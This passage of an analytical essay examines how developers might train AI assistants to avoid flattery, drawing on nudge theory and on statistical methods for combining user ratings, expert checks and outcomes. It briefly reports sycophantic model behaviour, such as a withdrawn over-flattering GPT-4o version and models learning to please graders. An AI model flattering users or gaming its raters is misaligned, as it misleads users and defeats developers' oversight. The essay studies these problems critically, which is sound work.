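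Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, sorts nudges into three groups. Some help people get what they already clearly want, as a signpost does. Others help people with a self-control problem. In the third group, people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes what they come to prefer. Sunstein illustrates this group with the example of Mary, which Collins (2018) reproduces in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. Mary prefers whichever health insurance plan she starts on, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Because she would be content with either, the planner can't use her own judgement to choose between them.

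Users of assistants fall into all three groups. A patient who asks for a starting dose wants the right number. A user who asks for frankness and later resents it has a self-control problem. But many users may be like Mary and come to prefer whichever manner their assistant has, in which case their satisfaction is not a reason to choose that manner.

Sugden (2017) replied that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the test, and that the book would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one. As *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises the reply, preferences that change with the setting can't be used to decide which setting people should be in.

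Sugden's own standard, from *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), is the range of options open to a person. A menu that contains everything on another and more gives the person at least as much opportunity, whether or not their preferences are consistent, so nobody has to work out what they truly want. For assistants, this standard favours offering both a supportive manner and a candid one, and letting users switch whenever they like. By this standard, a user who chooses support every time has made no error that a developer should correct.

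This approach is weaker for advice because people need to know what they are choosing. A diner can see the cake, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a user who selects "candid" can't easily tell whether the replies are candid. Choosing among options that look alike gives people little control. Sugden's standard therefore supports accurate labels and independent tests of them, even though it opposes choosing on the user's behalf.

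### When withholding flattery is paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. If a user asks whether their business plan will work and the assistant points out that the costs are wrong, it has done what the user asked. If the user dislikes the reply and rates it low, a developer who disregards the rating is holding the assistant to the user's own request. Flattery would have interfered with the user's choice by giving them something other than what they asked for.

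Beshears and colleagues describe a doctor's authority over a patient as delegated. The patient asks for advice and can ignore it. An assistant that gives unwelcome but accurate advice has the same kind of authority, as long as the user can reject it and still get help with what they decide to do.

The case is different if the user says, "I know I may be wrong, but tonight I just want some comfort." Refusing on the grounds that criticism would be better for them is paternalism, and so is reassuring them while steadily steering them towards an apology. The assistant could respect the request without misleading anyone by offering sympathy but not claiming that the parent behaved well. If the developer wants the assistant to mention the sister-in-law's feelings for her sake, that may or may not be justified, but it isn't paternalism, because it aims to protect someone other than the user.

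Most users don't say how frank they want the assistant to be, so the developer has to choose a default or ask them. When employers required new staff to state whether they wanted to join a savings plan, about 95% answered, and the enrolment rate was between the rates under automatic and opt-in enrolment. An assistant could ask once whether the user wants to hear the other side of personal conflicts. Some people will answer quickly to get rid of the question, but at least they won't be answering right after a flattering reply.

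How an assistant persuades matters as well. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, from "shaping", which exploits flaws in how they decide. An assistant that tells the parent the sister-in-law cried for the rest of Christmas is using rational persuasion. If it learns from millions of conversations which closing phrase makes people apologise, and then uses that phrase, it is shaping the parent's decision, even if the apology does good. Infante and colleagues object that this distinction again assumes an inner self with a will of its own. A developer can avoid that objection by asking instead whether the influence would still work if the assistant told the user about it.

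Beshears and colleagues argue that a government should advise people only when the various measures of their interests agree and they remain free to ignore the advice. Developers could adopt the same limit. The user's request, their later rating and the pharmacist all agree on the dose of labetalol, but the measures may conflict in the case of the quarrel. An assistant has to reply even then, but it can set out both sides and leave the judgement to the parent.

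### What developers have published

Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI instructs the assistant not to be sycophantic. The assistant should not change the facts in an answer because the user has revealed an opinion, and it should give useful criticism rather than praise when a user asks for criticism of their work. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on supporting users' ties to other people and discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

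The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also rejects sycophancy. Under it, Claude should consider people's long-term wellbeing and not encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it. The constitution also says Claude should avoid being paternalistic or moralising and should respect people's decisions about their own lives.

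The two documents largely agree on flattery, but they give a developer different things to check. Anyone can test whether an assistant's facts change with the user's opinion by asking the same question twice and stating a different opinion each time. It is much harder to establish whether a user would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant, and in practice the model has to guess. Even if it guesses well, the company's model is still judging what the user would think, which is the arrangement Sugden objects to.

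Neither document specifies how much weight users' ratings have in training, so neither fully discloses the alignment target. What training rewards can differ greatly from the stated aim. For example, the Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested often scored disempowering replies above better ones.

### Why companies keep ratings

Ratings cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within seconds, while experts charge for their time and outcomes can take months. Ratings also cover requests that no expert would think to test. The replies that people rate highly can also make them want to come back, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which gives companies another reason to value ratings. A company that makes its assistant more candid could lose users to a more flattering rival before they see the benefit.

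A defender of ratings may argue that a flattering product must be serving people if they keep choosing it, and Bernheim and Rangel prove something close to this for the case where every choice counts. In that case, a competitive market in which firms maximise profit is efficient however oddly consumers behave, meaning that no alternative would be better for everyone. But once some choices are set aside as misunderstandings, the same market can serve people badly in a way that competition doesn't correct.

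Some commercial pressure works against flattery. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days, when its behaviour was embarrassing the company. Customers who use an assistant to write software will notice if the software breaks. The incentive to flatter is probably strongest where users can't check the advice, which is also where their ratings are least informative.

### Evidence that would move each side

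A trial modelled on the Facebook experiment could test whether users have stable preferences about candour. The developer would randomly assign users a candid or an agreeable assistant for a month, then let everyone try both and choose which to keep. If most users in both groups chose the candid version, that would suggest their preference doesn't depend on what they are used to, and critics such as Infante and colleagues would have less reason to doubt it. If each group kept the version it started with, users would be like Mary, and developers could no longer defend either version by pointing to satisfied users.

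The results would probably differ by subject, so the trial should report them separately for medical questions, work and family conflicts. It would also need to allow for random changes of mind like those Keswani and colleagues found.

The case for letting users choose between a candid and an agreeable version of an AI system depends partly on whether they can tell the two apart. Researchers could test this by giving people a week with each version, unlabeled, and asking which was which. If most people guessed no better than chance, a setting marked "candid" would offer them little real choice, and the case for developers or outside testers to set standards would be stronger. If people could tell, and those who knowingly chose the agreeable version had no more regrets a year later than those who chose the candid one, it would be hard to justify overruling them for their own good. Their lack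 of regret would not settle objections from other people, such as the sister-in-law.

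## Combining the signals and checking them against each other

Developers already train on several signals at once. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI says it rewards answers on criteria that include whether they are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec and liked by users. The remaining dispute is whether one signal should overrule the others or all of them should count.

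The four signals fail on different questions, so a developer needs more than one to find the errors in any of them. The drawback is that using several makes it less clear who decides. A developer can give the most weight to whichever signal supports the release it wants, and outsiders can't see the weights.

| Signal | Delay | Cost | Who can distort it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Seconds | Almost nothing | The assistant, by pleasing or misleading the user | Errors the user can't see, especially in a pleasant answer |
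| Reflective endorsement | Days to months | The user's time, plus a comparison group | The assistant, and whoever chooses which facts the user learns | False beliefs the user never discovers |
| Expert judgement | Minutes to weeks | High per answer, lower once experts have written criteria for a grader | Experts with tastes of their own, and a model that learns to satisfy the grader | What a particular user values, and subjects where experts get little feedback |
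| Downstream outcome | Minutes for code, years for a family | Follow-up and large trials | The assistant, by turning away hard cases, and users who drop out | Results that have many causes, or that people value differently |

The assistant can influence all four signals, and training on any of them rewards it for doing so. Adding a second signal helps only if it is wrong about different answers than the first.

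### When agreement proves little

Suppose users and experts rate the same answers, and both groups like fluent writing. Each answer has a quality Q and a fluency F, which are independent of each other, and every quantity is in standard deviations from its average. Then

users' rating = a × Q + b × F + noise

experts' rating = c × Q + d × F + noise

and if the two groups' noise is unrelated,

correlation between the groups = a × c + b × d

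The developer sees only the total and can't tell how much of it comes from quality. In this invented table, users and experts have the same weights.

| What both groups respond to | Weight on quality | Weight on fluency | Correlation between the groups | Correlation of their average rating with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Fluency | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Fluency, and a dislike of something good answers need | −0.3 | 0.63 | 0.49 | −0.35 |

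The last row could arise if both groups mark answers down for warnings and admissions of doubt. Each group's ratings then correlate at −0.3 with quality, and their average correlates at −0.35, because averaging cancels some of the noise but none of the shared bias. Choosing the highest-rated of 16 answers would lower quality by 0.53 standard deviations using either group's ratings alone and by 0.61 using the average. Adding the experts' ratings would therefore make the result worse, while their agreement with users would make the developer more confident in it.

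Disagreement between signals is often more useful than agreement. If users and experts rank the same answers differently, at least one group is judging quality badly, and the developer knows which answers to examine. Agreement is stronger evidence when the signals have different weaknesses. A cheerful explanation doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests, so a high user rating and a passing test together are better evidence than two high ratings.

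AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters, share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten of them (five small models, each with two styles of prompt) choose the better of two replies. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

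effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Ten judges whose errors are correlated can be worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key may explain some of this overlap, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong.

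A more varied panel did not automatically give better verdicts either. Six leading models plus five weaker ones were worth 3.8 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models on the same benchmark. Changing the type of judge may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

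Consistency within one group doesn't guarantee accurate ratings either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries and measured how reliable each group's average was, on a scale where 1 means no noise. For coherence, the average of three experts scored 0.79 and the average of five crowdworkers scored 0.83. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, but a developer who tested only for reliability would have approved both.

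### Measuring quality with a flawed rating

A developer can use a checked set to distinguish the three rows of the table, because it compares ratings with quality directly, but the set has to be large enough. If ratings and quality have a correlation of −0.3 in 30 checked answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.60 to +0.07, so the developer can't be sure of the sign. With the same correlation in 200 checked answers, the interval runs from −0.42 to −0.17.

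Once the developer has a checked set, even an inverted rating becomes useful for measuring how good a model is. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few accurate measurements with many cheap, flawed ones. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give a version that adjusts to how informative the cheap ones are. Suppose a developer has n checked answers with ratings, and N more answers with ratings alone. Then

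estimated quality = average quality of checked answers + λ × (average rating of the other answers − average rating of checked answers)

The checked answers alone give an unbiased estimate, but a random sample can happen to contain unusually good or bad ones. The second part uses the ratings to correct for that bad luck. The best value of λ is

λ = covariance of quality and rating / ((1 + n/N) × variance of ratings)

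which is negative when users rate worse answers higher.

For example, let quality run from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and ratings from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their correlation is −0.6, the developer has checked 200 answers, and millions more have ratings. Then λ is −0.6 × 2/1.5 = −0.8. The checked answers have an average quality of 6.0 and an average rating of 5.2, while the rest have an average rating of 5.0. Users liked the checked answers slightly more than usual, which suggests that they were slightly worse than usual. The estimate is therefore

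6.0 − 0.8 × (5.0 − 5.2) = 6.16

The estimate is also more precise. In large samples, its variance is

(variance of quality / n) × (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

With a correlation r of −0.6 and a very large N, the last factor is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the ratings cut the variance by 36%. The margin of error shrinks from 0.28 to 0.22, as if the developer had checked about 312 answers instead of 200. A correlation of +0.6 would give the same gain, because the formula squares r. With only 1,000 further ratings, the variance would fall by 30%. With a correlation of −0.3 and a very large N, it would fall by 9%.

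How λ is tuned matters when ratings are inverted. The original method fixed it at 1, which assumes that ratings rise with quality. In this example, that would make the variance about two and a half times what it would be without ratings. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes a version that keeps λ between 0 and 1. Here, that version would set λ to 0, which would not increase the variance but would leave the information in the ratings unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that λ needs no such limit when estimating an average.

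The estimate works because the model stays fixed while the developer measures it, so the relation between ratings and quality in the checked answers also holds for the unchecked ones. Training would change that relation, so the developer still can't use the negative λ as a training reward.

The checked answers also have to be a random sample from the model the developer is measuring. Suppose an AI judge accepts 90% of model A's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A is correct 60% of the time, so the judge accepts 78% of its answers. Model B is correct 65% of the time, and its mistakes are easier to spot. The judge accepts 90% of B's correct answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, or 72.5% overall. If the developer checks only A's answers and assumes that the judge treats B the same way, the corrected figure for B is

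(0.725 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 42%

B is five points better than A but appears 18 points worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with real biology questions, where reusing one model's checks for another gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Training could cause the same error if it made a model more persuasive, so each new version needs its own checks.

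The method also cannot improve on whatever the developer treats as the truth. If the checkers are experts who like fluent writing, the correction will move the estimate closer to what they like.

### A weighted sum, a strict order or a limit

The three main ways to combine signals can select different answers. In this invented example, a pharmacist and a group of users scored three answers about labetalol from 0 to 10.

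| Answer | Pharmacist | Users | Sum weighted 80% to users | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete, but hard to read | 10 | 4 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Correct and clear, with a minor detail missing | 9 | 8 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Friendly, with the wrong dose | 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

A weighted sum chooses the answer with the wrong dose if user ratings get 80% of the weight, but the second answer if the weights are equal. Ranking answers by the pharmacist's score, with user ratings used only to break ties, chooses the first answer because the pharmacist gave it a 10 and the second a 9. If the developer instead keeps only answers that the pharmacist scored at least 8 and then picks the one users rated highest, the result is the second answer.

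**Weighted sums** are the simplest to train on, and they accept a small loss on one signal for a large gain on another. But they apply the same trade-off in every case. With 80% of the weight on users, one extra point from users makes up for four points lost with the pharmacist, whether the error is a misplaced comma or a fivefold overdose. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training on a single total tends to favour whichever goals are easiest to improve. Adding a new signal also reduces the influence of those already in the sum, as happened when OpenAI added a reward for thumbs-up clicks.

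The weights can also have a different effect from the one the developer intended. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, studied training that adds secondary rewards, such as one for brevity, to a main reward, such as one for getting a maths answer right. A common method compares several answers to the same prompt and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If all eight answers in a group are correct, they all get the same main reward, and the method magnifies any difference in length. In one of their examples, a correct answer that scores 0.01 lower for brevity than the other seven loses 2.47 points, while each wrong answer in a group of four correct and four wrong loses only 1.87.

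**A strict order** compares answers on the most important signal and uses the next one only to break ties. Less important signals can therefore never override the top one, but even a tiny difference in the top signal decides the comparison. If a pharmacist's scores vary by half a point from one day to the next, a lead of 9.1 to 9.0 is mostly chance, yet it would override a clear preference among users. *SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness before helpfulness, notes that following such an order exactly can take too much computation or be infeasible when training a language model, so it uses an approximation.

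A reward that approximates a priority order among criteria can fail to preserve that order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas, using five primary criteria and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones therefore earns 7, more than the 5 earned by an idea that meets all five primary criteria.

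Other recent results are more encouraging. Leng and colleagues trained three models on maths, coding, following instructions and writing. Dropping the secondary rewards raised maths scores by more than seven points but lowered writing scores by more than four. Their method kept the secondary rewards but adjusted them so that they could never favour an answer with a lower main reward. By default, it ignored the secondary rewards among answers with full marks. On all three models, average scores across 15 benchmarks were more than four points higher than with the ordinary sum. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a model to learn from several specialist models in order of priority. It kept its top-priority abilities better than with the other methods they tested.

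A strict order passes on any bias in the top signal. For writing, Leng and colleagues' main reward came from an AI judge, and the improvement was smaller when a second judge scored the results. They warn that the first judge and the secondary reward may share preferences, as users and experts did in the two-factor model.

**Limits** let the developer train on one signal only within bounds that another signal sets. A method called Safe RLHF trains one model to predict which replies people find helpful and another to predict which they find harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its aim in a compact form:

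maximise: average helpfulness score − β × (distance from the starting model)

subject to: average harm score ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. For the answers about labetalol, users' ratings could take the place of helpfulness, and a score for medical errors the place of harm. In practice, developers train on the reward minus μ times the harm score. They raise μ while average harm exceeds the limit and lower it when there is room to spare. The design is then a weighted sum whose weights adjust until the model respects the limit.

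A model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm, then test the model on prompts they have held back. It passes only if

average harm + t × (standard deviation / √number of prompts) ≤ τ

where t depends on the confidence required. Suppose the limit is 0, and 4,000 test prompts give an average of −0.03 with a standard deviation of 2. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28 and the left side is +0.01, so the model fails although its average is within the limit. The developer then keeps the old model or collects more data.

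In 30 trials with a small model, their procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. That is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, though a true rate of 9% would also produce no failures about 6% of the time. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 compared a larger model trained this way with its Safe RLHF counterpart. It judged the new model more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. The models had at most about three billion parameters, so these results don't show how the method would work on a leading assistant.

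The guarantee covers only the harm model's scores, and it assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of prompts. If the harm model doesn't score flattery as harmful, a flattering assistant will pass. A limit on the average can also allow rare disasters. If 99 replies score −1 and one scores +50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of 0. Some newer methods limit the whole distribution of scores for this reason.

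If the rating is inverted, so that less accurate answers score higher, training will lower accuracy to the developer's limit. A developer that requires an average accuracy of 8 will get 8, so it should set the limit at a level it would accept. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose only stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy, so a model that already flattered people before RLHF may still do so afterwards.

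### A drug dose, a quarrel and a poem

Three requests show where defenders of the four signals would agree. In the first, a patient asks for the usual starting dose of labetalol. In the second, a user wants help writing an angry message to a friend who has cancelled dinner for the third time. In the third, someone wants a poem to read at a wedding. The table gives the evidence that defenders of each signal would probably put first.

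| Position | Drug dose | Quarrel with a friend | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | A pharmacist's check, then users' ratings of clarity | The user's rating, with separate questions about fairness and tone | The user's choice |
| Reflective endorsement | A pharmacist's check, which an informed patient would want | The user's rating after hearing the friend's side | The user's choice after reading the poem again |
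| Expert judgement | A pharmacist's check | A therapist's criteria for a fair reply | The user's choice, with an editor's suggestions |
| Downstream outcomes | Clinical trials, which the pharmacist also relies on | Whether the user got what they wanted from the friendship | Whether the user was glad to have read it at the wedding |

For the dose, people holding any of the positions can accept the published evidence as the test of accuracy. A strict order works well because many answers will state the correct dose, and users' ratings can then be used to choose among them. A limit also works if it applies to every answer rather than to the average. A weighted sum is harder to defend because a friendly enough manner could offset a dangerous mistake.

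Nearly everyone would defer to the user on the poem. An expert may find it sentimental, but that is no reason to overrule someone who loves it. Automatic graders are a poor substitute for people on creative work. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with the average of three people's and found correlations of 0.58 for images but only 0.16 for invented acronyms. It also reports that users' evaluations of AI models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, so a developer collecting ratings of poems should hide which model suggested each one. The only obvious limit is factual accuracy, since the assistant shouldn't invent a poem and attribute it to Emily Dickinson.

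The signals conflict when a user asks for help with a message to a friend after a quarrel. A reply that calls the friend selfish and makes the message harsher may please the user that night but embarrass them a week later. A therapist might object that the reply presents a guess about the friend's motives as a fact. Outcomes don't settle the matter either, because some friendships are better ended and advice like this is close to a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after using it.

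A weighted sum would require deciding how much comfort now matters relative to the friendship later, and different users would decide differently. Ranking outcomes strictly first would mean waiting months or relying on early signs, and the user's own view of the friendship would barely count. Setting limits requires less agreement, because people who disagree about the best reply may still accept that the assistant shouldn't invent the friend's motives, should acknowledge that it has heard only one side, and shouldn't call its support an objective judgement.

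Within those limits, a defender of stated preferences would train on tonight's rating, while a defender of reflective endorsement would wait for next week's. The developer can collect both from a random sample of users and compare which replies score higher on each. If the same reply scores higher on both, it doesn't matter which rating the developer trains on, though both could still be wrong if the user never hears the friend's side. If different replies score higher, the developer can ask what the user learned between the two ratings, and whether they learned it from the friend or the assistant.
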